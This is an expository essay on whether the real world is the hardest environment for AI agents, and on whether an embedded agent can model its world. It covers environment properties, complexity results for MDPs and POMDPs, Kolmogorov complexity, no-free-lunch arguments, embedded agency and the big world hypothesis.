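# Whether the real world is too complex for any agent or computer to model, and why agents need not handle the hardest environments

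## What makes one environment harder than another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations from its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals. Its environment is the source of those observations and everything its actions affect. Thermostats, chess programs, robots and people all count as agents, and their environments range from the temperature of one room to the traffic of a city. The difficulty of the environment largely determines what kind of agent is good enough, and sometimes whether any affordable machine could do the job.

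One argument about the limits of agents has three steps. First, the real world is the hardest kind of environment an agent can face. Second, no agent or computer inside the world could hold a complete model of it (a representation that predicts how it will change) or simulate it in full by running such a model step by step. Third, because memory, time and energy are scarce, designers therefore do better to build agents for environments those agents can handle. All three claims sound plausible, and each seems to follow from the one before, mainly because the words "hard" and "complex" can change meaning between steps. For example, a world could be far too big to store and still be easy to act in.

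### Agents, states and policies

A warehouse robot carries shelves of goods to the people who pack orders. The state of its environment is a full description of the warehouse at one moment, including the position and speed of every robot, the contents of every shelf, and any box that has fallen into an aisle. The robot's observations contain much less information. A camera reads a marker on the floor, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a dispatch computer sends the next order. The robot's actions are driving, turning, lifting, setting down and waiting.

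A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. "Brake if anything stands within a metre" is part of a policy. This braking rule works without a model of the warehouse, which would add predictions, such as that the robot ahead will clear the crossing in two seconds.

Any policy can be written as a table with one row for each possible history of observations. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, estimates how long such tables would be. Chess needs at least $10^{150}$ rows. For one hour of driving with a single video camera, the number of rows has about 250 billion digits. The observable universe holds fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody could store or fill in either table. But a short program can produce the same behaviour as a very long table. Engineers once looked up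 square roots in printed tables, and now a five-line calculator program computes them.

### Seven distinctions

Russell and Norvig's original *Intelligent Agents* (1995) sorted environments by five distinctions, and the third edition has seven.

An environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors detect its complete state at every moment, and partially observable if the readings are noisy or the sensors miss part of the state. A taxi's cameras, for example, can't show where another driver means to turn. An environment is multiagent if it contains something else, such as a chess opponent but not a gust of wind, that pursues a goal whose success depends on what the first agent does. It is deterministic if the current state and the chosen action fix the next state, and stochastic if chance plays a part.

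In an episodic environment, each decision is independent of the others, as when a machine accepts or rejects parts on a belt. In a sequential environment, each choice affects later options. A static environment stays the same while the agent deliberates, whereas a dynamic one keeps changing. Russell and Norvig call chess with a clock semidynamic because the clock runs while a player thinks, even though the board does not change. Discrete environments have separate states, moments and moves, whereas continuous ones contain quantities that vary smoothly, such as speed and steering angle.

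Finally, an environment is known if the agent or its designer knows the rules that determine the outcomes of actions. Strictly, this describes the agent's or designer's knowledge rather than the environment, and it is independent of observability. A solitaire player knows every rule but cannot see the face-down cards, while someone new to a video game may see everything on the screen without knowing what the buttons do.

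| Distinction | Thermostat | Chess with a clock | Warehouse robot | City taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Full, for its task | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Number of agents | One | Two | Many | Many |
| Deterministic or stochastic | Stochastic | Deterministic | Stochastic | Stochastic |
| Episodic or sequential | Sequential | Sequential | Sequential | Sequential |
| Static or dynamic | Dynamic | Semidynamic | Dynamic | Dynamic |
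| Discrete or continuous | Continuous | Discrete | Continuous | Continuous |
| Known or unknown | Known | Known | Known | Mostly known |

The entries for chess and the taxi are Russell and Norvig's. Those in the other two columns are based on their definitions and some judgement. The thermostat's environment counts as fully observable because its decision depends only on its one reading, and as stochastic because someone may open a window.

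Russell and Norvig describe the hardest environment as partially observable, multiagent, stochastic, sequential, dynamic, continuous and unknown. The claim that the real world is the hardest kind of environment comes almost directly from this list. *Environment types*, a lecture slide from the National University of Singapore, says that the real world "of course" has the harder value for six of these seven properties.

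But the table's labels show what kinds of difficulty an environment has, not how much of each. The thermostat has the hard value in four rows, and chess has it in only two, plus perhaps half a row for the clock. Yet a two-line rule can run a thermostat, while strong chess takes a great deal of search. Poole and Mackworth's *Designing Agents* uses the thermostat as an example of a device that needs very little computation of its own. The columns for the warehouse robot and the taxi are also nearly identical, although a warehouse owner can make the robot's task easier by marking the floor, controlling the lighting and keeping strangers out.

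Some kinds of difficulty also matter more than others. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, list ten dimensions of their own, including how far ahead the agent plans and how much computing it can do. They judge that uncertainty in sensing probably has the greatest effect on how complex the agent's reasoning must be, and theorems about decision problems largely support this.

The labels also describe a task more than a place, and people who call "the real world" hard usually have a demanding task in mind. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt under constant lighting, sees only familiar parts and has two possible actions. Its environment is real but quite simple. They also say that the Internet, which is artificial, rivals the physical world in complexity.

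### Four meanings of "complex"

An environment's complexity can be measured in at least four ways: the number of states it can be in, the length of its shortest description, the amount of computation needed to determine its next state, and the amount needed to find a good action in it.

The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of facts needed to describe an environment. Thirty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of thirty warehouse aisles is blocked, give $2^{30}$ combinations, which is more than a billion. Tromp estimates in *John's Chess Playground* that there are about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ legal chess positions. For continuous quantities, the count depends on how finely someone divides them. Poole and Mackworth use only six states for a thermostat: the heater is off or heating, and the room is cold, comfortable or hot. Those six states leave out nearly everything about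 the room but are enough to control its temperature. A large number of states need not make an environment hard either, because an agent can often reason about the thirty facts without listing the billion states.

Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object exactly. For a string $x$ and a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program,

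$$K(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Switching to a different universal computer changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used $K$ to grade environments. Their score for an agent is the sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments whose total reward is bounded, with each environment $\mu$ weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so simple environments dominate the score.

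A serious practical drawback of the measure is that no program can compute it in general, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) acknowledges. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose description length exceeds a billion bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. People can still find upper bounds by compressing the object as well as they know how.

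An environment can be hard even if its rules are short. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, runs on an unbounded grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive only if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive only if exactly three are. Computing one step takes a few additions per cell, yet the Game of Life can run any program. Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, built a working circuit inside it using streams of small patterns, called spaceships, that travel across the grid. A spaceship at a given beat stands for 1 and a gap for 0, and collisions between streams act as logic gates.

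Myreen and Carneiro's circuit, built in the Game of Life, computes the Game of Life itself. A block of 3,150 by 3,150 cells, nearly ten million, represents each cell in the simulated grid. In each block, a loop of gates stores whether the cell is alive, wires bring in the values of its eight neighbours, and adders count them. Myreen and Carneiro proved the circuit correct in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The grid's next state is easy to compute, but because the grid can host any computation, questions about its distant future can be as hard as any question about computer programs. For example, no general method can determine whether a given pattern will ever appear from a given start.

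By contrast, an environment that displays a long random string one bit at a time has a long description but is easy to store and trivial to run. If the string records a million coin tosses, its description length is almost certainly about a million bits, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. But a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs, and the environment needs a single lookup per step.

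Even if the physical world follows short laws, its state may not have a short description. For example, the rules of the Game of Life take two lines, but describing a large grid that starts from coin tosses takes those two lines plus the result of every toss.

The difficulty of finding a good action can vary independently of all of these. A beginner can work out the chess position that follows from a move, but even a grandmaster may fail to find the right move. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) compares chess with a self-driving car whose task is to roll forward one yard. The car's surroundings may contain thousands of distinct objects, other agents and relationships, but hardly any of them matter to the task. The paper also gives the example of adding a boulder to a maze. The boulder makes the environment more complex because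 it is a new kind of object, but it makes the maze easier to solve if it blocks a wrong turning.

### What belongs to the environment and what to the agent

Doctor and colleagues use this observation to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic complexity. They call a setting and the tasks in it a domain. Intrinsic complexity exists whether or not any agent acts in the domain. It covers the setting's objects, other agents, relations, rules and events, and the possible paths to completing a task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the particular agent and its task: how the task is scored, which goals and plans are possible, and what physical and mental skills the agent has. For example, a large rock can stop a robot vacuum cleaner but not a bulldozer.

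The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic complexity is less clear than the names suggest. Doctor and colleagues describe extrinsic complexity as dependent on the agent and the task, yet they count the paths to completing a task as intrinsic. The distinction is mainly useful for comparing agents. If the setting and task stay the same and only the agent changes, any change in complexity is extrinsic.

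The same paper describes an underwater vehicle whose developers first tested its planning software in a simulator, where each change in a sensor reading meant a real change in the state. In open water, noise produced many different readings for what was effectively one state, which can make this kind of software replan constantly while the vehicle drifts off course. The developers used bounding boxes to group the readings, which reduced the number of distinct observations until the existing planner could handle them.

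In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues try to measure how complex different environments are. One test case is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. At the resolution they chose, the two-dimensional version has $10^6$ states, and a three-dimensional version with one moving ball has $10^{24}$. They then raised gravity in the two-dimensional version from 9.8 to 250 metres per second squared and changed nothing else. The number of states stayed the same, and the estimated share of action sequences that keep the pole up barely moved, from 0.117 to 0.112. Yet the average performance of a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error what each action is worth, fell by roughly half.

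Gravity is a property of the domain, so a good intrinsic measure should change when gravity does, but these two measures hardly change. This is a reason to distrust any single figure for an environment's complexity, including a very large one.

What the agent sees can also affect how hard a game is, even if the game stays the same. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) trained a deep Q-network on several small games, separately using an image of the screen and the state itself as input, and measured its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible play. The network consistently did worse with the state in Breakout and Freeway, two old arcade games. It did worse with the image on a simple grid, and its regret was high with either input in Frozen Lake. A single linear formula that predicted regret from standard hardness measures fitted poorly across all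 the games, but separate formulas for each type of input, or for each class of game, fitted better.

People who build training environments for language models now routinely face this problem. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some builders measure difficulty by counting steps, tools, entities or lines of code, which are features of the environment. Others calibrate difficulty against the performance of strong models or people, so their measure also depends on an agent.

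*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), on agents that work through a computer's command line, proposes a way to separate an environment's difficulty from an agent's weakness. It first calculates how improbable a sequence of steps through a task is for a particular model. It then repeats the calculation with a reference distribution that represents broad knowledge of the world, and treats the result as the environment's difficulty. It subtracts this from the first result and attributes the remaining difficulty to the model's weakness. The subtraction gives a definite answer once the reference is fixed, but a different reference would divide the difficulty differently between the environment and the agent.

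## Is the real world the hardest kind of environment?

Some people argue that the real world is the hardest kind of environment because it falls on the harder side of nearly every distinction between environments, which makes it Russell and Norvig's hardest case. Helmert (2026) teaches the same view in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a course at the University of Basel.

Some of these properties produce others. According to *Intelligent Agents*, most real situations have too many unobserved aspects for anyone to track, so an agent has to treat the outcomes as random. A tyre that bursts without warning looks random to the driver, although someone who knew the condition of every layer of rubber might have expected it. The fourth edition adds that an agent may not know what counts as good performance, for instance because it doesn't know what its user wants.

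Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. It shows how much harder hidden states, additional agents and long time horizons can make a problem.

### When the agent sees everything

Theorists usually describe a fully observable decision problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent collects rewards.

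Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that collects mail, brings coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe the state: the robot's location (five possibilities), the laboratory's tidiness (five levels) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is mail in the box. Together they allow $5 \times 5 \times 2^4 = 400$ states. If the robot can see the state, a program can find its best policy by working backwards from the final step. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest total reward the robot can expect from state $s$ with $t$ steps left, and let $V_0$ be zero. Then

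$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big].$$

For each state, the program tries every action $a$, adds the expected immediate reward $R$ to the average value of the states $s'$ that may follow, and keeps the best result. The robot has seven actions, so each step backwards takes about $400 \times 7 \times 400$, or 1.1 million, multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

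P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Fully observable decision problems are in P. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that they are also P-complete, so they are among the hardest problems in P, and using many processors at once probably won't speed them up much.

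Here, however, "size" means the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten more yes-or-no facts would give the office robot 409,600 states, and each step would take more than a trillion multiplications. Giving the program a compact description in terms of features does not provide a shortcut in every case. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with such a description, finding even an approximately optimal policy is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so planning can be intractable even for an agent that sees everything.

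### When part of the state is hidden

The office robot can detect waiting mail only from inside the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss it. This kind of decision problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the best action depends on everything the agent has done and seen.

Suppose an agent has four actions and receives one of ten observations after each action. One step can then go 40 ways, and ten steps can produce $40^{10}$ different histories, or about $10^{16}$. A program that examined a billion histories per second would need about four months to examine them all. For twenty steps, it would need 3.5 million billion years, some 250,000 times the age of the universe.

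The same program would need very little memory. It could follow one history to the end, record the reward, back up one step and try the next possibility, storing only the current history and some running totals. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so a fast method for all of them would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. They considered this even less likely than a fast method for the NP-complete problems, for which checking a proposed answer is quick but finding one appears to be slow.

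The agent can replace its history with a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state, without losing anything useful. But different histories can lead to different beliefs, so in bad cases the number of beliefs to plan for grows as quickly as the number of histories. Lusena and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a policy close to the best for every POMDP unless P equals PSPACE, which hardly any theorist expects.

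### More agents and no deadline

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, consider teams whose members share a goal but make separate observations. Two robots pushing a box are an example, since communicating takes time away from pushing. A planner has to give each robot a policy in advance.

A single agent can work out the best action after each history separately. This doesn't work with two robots, because the value of one robot's push depends on what the other does after observations that the first never receives. So the planner has to choose two complete policies together. If each robot acts for ten steps and has ten possible observations per step, its policy is a table with about 1.1 billion rows. With four possible actions in each row, the number of possible tables has about 670 million digits.

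Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that these problems are complete for NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. Their proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must cover a board and only certain tiles may be next to each other. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a board with a million squares on each side, a trillion in total. In the matching decision problem, each agent sees one of two randomly chosen squares and chooses a tile for it. The agents lose reward if their tiles break a rule. They can be sure of avoiding this loss only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole board, so finding their best policies is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

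In a longer paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that the problem is just as hard for two agents whose combined observations would reveal the entire state. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for these team problems, and solving them probably takes doubly exponential time. The theorem covers only cooperating agents, but a city taxi also has to deal with strangers who have their own goals.

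The problem is harder still when the horizon has no limit. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, studied agents that act over an infinite or indefinite period with only probabilistic information about the state. They proved that the question of whether some policy beats a given score is undecidable, meaning that no program can always answer it, however long it runs.

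| Decision problem | Difficulty | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full view, every state listed | P-complete | Work grows as a power of the number of states |
| One agent, full view, compact description by features | EXP-hard | No polynomial-time method works in every case |
| One agent, hidden state, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Little memory, but probably exponential time |
| Cooperating agents, separate observations, finite horizon | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method, and probably doubly exponential time |
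| One agent, hidden state, unlimited horizon | Undecidable | No program is right in every case |

Undecidability is probably the result that matters least in practice. Many models discount the future, for example by making each step's reward count for 90% as much as the one before. All rewards after the 200th step are then worth less than a billionth of the greatest possible total, so a long enough finite plan can get as close to the best score as anyone could want. Only the exact comparison of the best score with a threshold remains undecidable. Without discounting, even a good approximation can be uncomputable, but real machines wear out, so their horizons are finite, though they can be enormous. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for ten years makes about three billion of them.

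### Worst cases and single cases

The real world can be partially observable without being intractable, even though partially observable problems are PSPACE-complete. Complexity results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases in an infinite collection grows with their size, but the real world together with one task is a single case. Belonging to the class of POMDPs also doesn't by itself make an environment hard, because every fully observable problem is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state.

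Lusena and colleagues note that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, but are not guaranteed to be so on all of them. In one of their examples, a standard test problem with hidden state called McCallum's maze, an agent can act optimally with a single bit of memory. Restricting an agent to small policies also helps in general. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), finding the best small policy belongs to a class inside PSPACE that is probably easier, though still hard.

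More recent work looks for features that make hidden states manageable. *Revelations* (2024) describes POMDPs in which the agent is certain to learn the exact state from time to time, and proves that many questions about them are decidable. Warehouse robots similarly learn at least their own position each time they pass a floor marker. These problems can still require a lot of computation. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2026) proves that estimating the best long-run average reward in them is complete for exponential time. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) considers agents that don't know which of several possible environments they are in, and finds that some kinds of problem are still tractable.

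### Harder worlds than this one

It is easy to invent environments that are harder than the real world. One example is a lock with a hundred switches that gives a reward only for one randomly chosen setting. An agent learns nothing from a wrong setting except not to try it again, so it needs about $6 \times 10^{29}$ attempts on average, even though the rules fit in a sentence and it can see every switch.

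An adversarial environment can be harder to predict than a random one. Suppose a program predicts the next bit in a sequence. A second program can run a copy of it, wait for its prediction and then produce the opposite bit. The predictor is wrong every time, whereas guessing by coin toss would be right about half the time. This works against any predictor, however sophisticated, as long as the environment has a copy of it and slightly more computing power.

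An environment can also require answers that no computer could always give. It might show the agent a program at each step and reward the agent for correctly saying whether that program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question in every case.

Changing the physics of a decision problem can make it harder. Barry, Barry and Aaronson (2014), in *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes*, replaced the ordinary states of a POMDP with quantum ones. Deciding whether a policy can achieve at least a certain value remained exactly as hard, but whether a policy can reach a goal state, which is decidable for ordinary POMDPs, became undecidable.

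### Learning in an average world

The no-free-lunch theorems compare the real world with all logically possible worlds. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) illustrates the idea with nine-pixel images, each pixel black or white. There are $2^9 = 512$ such images. If each is labeled either "cat" or "not cat", there are $2^{512}$, about $10^{154}$, ways to label the whole set.

Suppose a program has seen the correct labels of 511 images and has to guess the label of the last one. Two of the $10^{154}$ labellings agree with everything it has seen, and they disagree about the last image. If every labelling is equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right. The same is true if the program has seen only ten images, or none. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learning method is right half the time on images it hasn't seen.

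The same reasoning applies to agents. If every rule connecting past observations to future ones were equally likely, experience would be useless and no agent could do better than one that acted at random. People and machines do learn from experience, so the real world must be far easier than the average possible world.

### Why the real world can be learned

Roberts attributes this ease to physics. Consider 100 small magnets, each pointing up or down. If every group of them could interact with its own strength, a physicist would need about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, numbers to describe the system. In practice interactions are sparse, meaning only a few things take part in each. If magnets interact only in pairs, 4,950 numbers are enough. Interactions are also local, meaning things affect only what is near them. If the magnets sit in a ring and only neighbours interact, the count falls to 100.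 Finally, the laws of physics are the same everywhere. If every neighbouring pair interacts with the same strength, one number is enough, however many magnets there are.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, apply a similar argument to the data that neural networks learn from. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels can take $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ forms. Specifying an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would require a separate probability for each form, yet networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers classify such images well. Lin and colleagues argue that this is possible because networks work for a minute fraction of all possible data sets, and the laws of physics produce data from nearly the same fraction.

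They also point out that nature builds complicated things in a series of simpler steps. About ten cosmological numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of the early universe. These statistics shape the faint radiation from which the Planck satellite collected about $10^{12}$ readings. Each step has a short description, so a network with many layers can undo the steps one at a time. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise identifies locality and compositionality (building wholes from parts) as the two main principles behind deep learning's success.

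This is a good reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, but it has limits. Lin and colleagues concede that if some variables in a simple system go unrecorded, the pattern in the rest generally becomes quite complicated. An agent in a partially observable world faces this problem, because its sensors miss most of the variables even though the laws it has to learn are simple.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) raises a different objection, that the simplicity of physical laws doesn't answer the more interesting question of how networks find useful functions. Those laws relate particles and fields, while a useful network has to recognise a dog from pixels. Roberts acknowledges a related puzzle, which is that networks can also memorise completely random labels, so a good fit to the training data doesn't show that they have found real structure. The evidence for structure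 is that they also succeed on new examples.

A world can also be easy to learn but hard to plan in. The Game of Life has all three of Roberts's properties, and a learner could work out its rules from a short recording, yet no method can answer every question about its distant future. Similarly, the EXP-hard planning problems have compact descriptions only because each feature depends directly on a few others, but planning can still take exponential time. Special-purpose methods can exploit this structure, and Boutilier and colleagues found that many planning problems of practical interest have plenty of it.

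Roberts also speculates that agents may need structure to exist at all. Without locality, any small disturbance would immediately affect the whole system, and an observer would have nothing stable to measure or remember. If this is right, the worst worlds in the no-free-lunch average contain no agents. An agent in a structured world could still face an unstructured problem, such as a hundred-switch lock or a well-encrypted message, which cryptographers design to look as random as data from an unstructured world.

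### The sense in which "hardest" holds

These patches point to the best argument for calling the real world the hardest environment. *Intelligent Agents* describes chess as a "tiny, well-behaved fragment of the real world", and the same could be said of any game or simulator that people build. Each one runs on a physical board or computer, so acting well in it is itself a real-world task. The hardest real-world tasks must therefore be at least as hard as the hardest tasks in any environment people can build. The argument doesn't cover environments that nobody can build, such as one that always correctly reports whether a program will stop.

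An agent that had to be ready for any task would face all of this difficulty. Similarly, Poole and Mackworth write in *Dimensions of Complexity of Intelligent Agents* that a really intelligent agent has to be complex in all of their dimensions. They add that the designer of a particular agent should make whatever simplifying assumptions suit it. Most agents have particular jobs. The conveyor-belt robot's job, for example, is much easier than opening a simulated lock with a hundred switches.

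## Can an agent or computer hold a complete model of the world that contains it?

The next claim is that no agent or computer inside the world could hold a complete model of it. Researchers call an agent embedded if it is part of the environment it acts in and runs on that environment's resources. Every real robot, person and computer is embedded, and a limit on what any of them can record follows from simple counting.

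### The counting argument

Imagine a world of five switches, each on or off. Three of them are an agent's memory, and the other two are the rest of the world. The world can be in $2^5 = 32$ states, but the memory can be in only $2^3 = 8$. To be able to record any state of the world exactly, the agent would need 32 different memory states. Since it has only eight, some states of the world must share a memory state, and the agent can't tell those apart.

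If an agent has $N$ possible states and everything outside it has $W$, the whole world has $N \times W$. Whenever $W$ is at least two, that is more than $N$, so the agent has too few states to have a different one for each state of the world. This is still true if the agent is bigger. In a world of five on-off switches, an agent that uses four of them as memory has only 16 memory states for the world's 32 states.

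The argument assumes that memory is finite. An infinite memory could avoid the problem, because every pair of whole numbers can be given a whole number of its own. The argument also assumes that the rest of the world can vary independently of the agent. If the two outside switches always copied two of the agent's, only eight states of the world would ever occur, and the agent could distinguish them all. Physical laws rule out many combinations, but a pebble on another continent can lie in a great many positions no matter what a warehouse robot has in memory.

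The counting argument covers every state the world might be in, but the world's actual state may have a short description. Suppose a grid in the Game of Life started from a small pattern a trillion steps ago. The rules, the starting pattern and the number of steps determine every cell, and a computer inside the grid could store all three on a single page. Working out the present state from them could take a trillion steps of simulation, and the result might be far too large to store.

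### A model that includes its owner

If a warehouse's dispatch computer held a complete model of the warehouse, the model would have to include the computer itself, because the contents of its memory affect where the robots go next. Suppose the computer has one gigabyte of memory. An exact copy of the contents would fill it and leave no room to model the robots and shelves. Compression would rarely help, because most possible contents are as hard to compress as a record of coin tosses. Storing the copy would also change the memory, so the copy would have to include a copy of itself, and so on without end.

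Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this regress in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it, or even of every environment it might be in, and think through every course of action. An embedded agent, which is part of its environment, can't straightforwardly do any of this. *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's online version of part of the same work, explains how this affects Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence.

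A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. After seeing evidence $e$, it revises the probability of each hypothesis $h$:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

Hypotheses that predicted the evidence well gain probability, and the others lose it. Theorists usually assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. An agent much smaller than its world usually can't meet this condition.

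Even if every hypothesis on the reasoner's list is false, the reasoner still predicts about as well as the best of them in the long run. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024. However much evidence arrives, the reasoner's total loss from poor predictions, measured in bits, can never exceed that hypothesis's own loss by more than $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits.

Its beliefs can still go badly wrong. Suppose someone keeps tossing a fair coin, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. When heads is ten ahead, the reasoner gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the coin favours heads. Sooner or later tails will be ten ahead and the reasoner will be equally sure of the opposite, and these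 swings never stop. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad and the reasoner may misidentify causes.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment and, like Legg and Hutter's score, favours simple ones. No computer can run it. Demski and Garrabrant object instead that AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent far larger than the world it has to learn about. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those the agent considers.

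A small agent might have the right hypothesis and still be unable to use it. A meteorologist could be certain of the equations that govern the atmosphere but lack the computing power to work out whether they predict rain on Tuesday. If it rains, the meteorologist can't use Bayes' law to update on it without the probability that the equations gave to rain. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. They point out that human mathematicians seem to cope with it, although nobody has a full theory of how.

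A small agent might still reason well, but in a different way. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2020) modelled a learner as a machine with a limited number of memory states. The best way for it to learn was close to Bayesian when the world was simple relative to its memory, but quite different when the world was complex.

Other agents make the world even harder to model. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to simulate the other, each simulation has to contain the other and neither finishes. One remedy is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to define agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations.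 These agents consider hypotheses that include the true universe, with themselves in it, so their predictions converge on the truth. Like AIXI, however, they are idealisations that need unlimited computing power.

### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Such an agent can only approximate the world, and it has to keep updating its approximations as it moves from one part of the world to another.

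Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers will not let an agent model the world completely, because more computing power also makes the world more complex for the agent. One reason is that sensors improve. A camera that takes thirty one-megapixel colour images a second produces about 90 megabytes of raw data per second, while an eight-megapixel camera shooting at the same rate produces about 720. The other reason is that other agents get faster computers too. When a trading firm doubles its program's computing power, its competitors may have doubled theirs.

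This argument works best where agents compete. The rules of chess are the same on a faster computer, but the opponents get stronger. Finer sensors give an agent more information, but the agent doesn't necessarily need more. A thermostat, for example, can work without the extra detail from a better camera.

Sutton gives a simpler argument in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He says the world must be much more complex than any one agent because it contains many other agents. For example, what other people are thinking matters to him, but no simulator can supply it. Javed accepts that agents can benefit from simulators, but wants them to learn their own models from experience so that they can correct the errors themselves.

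The world's size alone doesn't show that an agent needs to keep learning. In Amii (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's announcement of an earlier talk by Javed, the hypothesis includes the further claim that the agent also can't represent the best policy. Critics can accept that the world is enormous but reject this claim, because a problem in a huge environment may have a simple solution. The car that only has to roll forward one yard is an extreme case. How many real problems have simple solutions is an empirical question, and a few examples on either side can't settle it because the hypothesis covers only "many" problems.

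*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). One argument for the platonic hypothesis is that as larger models have to solve more tasks, fewer functions can solve them all. If so, models trained on enough tasks may converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in such a model might work in the real world without further training.

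The two hypotheses conflict more over how far a model can compress the way the world changes than over how far it can compress the world's present state. A network that had learned every physical law exactly would still lack information about what was inside a closed box, and by the counting argument it couldn't store the position of everything in the world that contained it.

### A formal version

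Researchers often study big worlds by giving an agent an arbitrary limit, such as a cap on its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent is inside its environment.

They start with what they call a universal-local environment. It can run any program, and the same local rule updates every part of it. At any moment only finitely many places are not blank, but their number has no upper limit. In their example, the Game of Life, a cell's state two steps ahead depends on a $5 \times 5$ block of cells.

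An agent in this environment is an embedded automaton, a machine that occupies a finite set of cells. Some of the cells receive input, some hold the agent's internal state, and some produce output. The environment's own rule does all the agent's computing. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything that affects the internal cells arrives through the input cells, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states.

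The agent has finitely many states, so it can't produce every behaviour. For example, with ten bits of internal state and a constant input, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. It is also coarser and slower than its environment, because any machine needs some minimum number of cells and the environment may take several steps to carry out one of the machine's. Myreen and Carneiro's circuit, for instance, uses a huge block for each cell it simulates.

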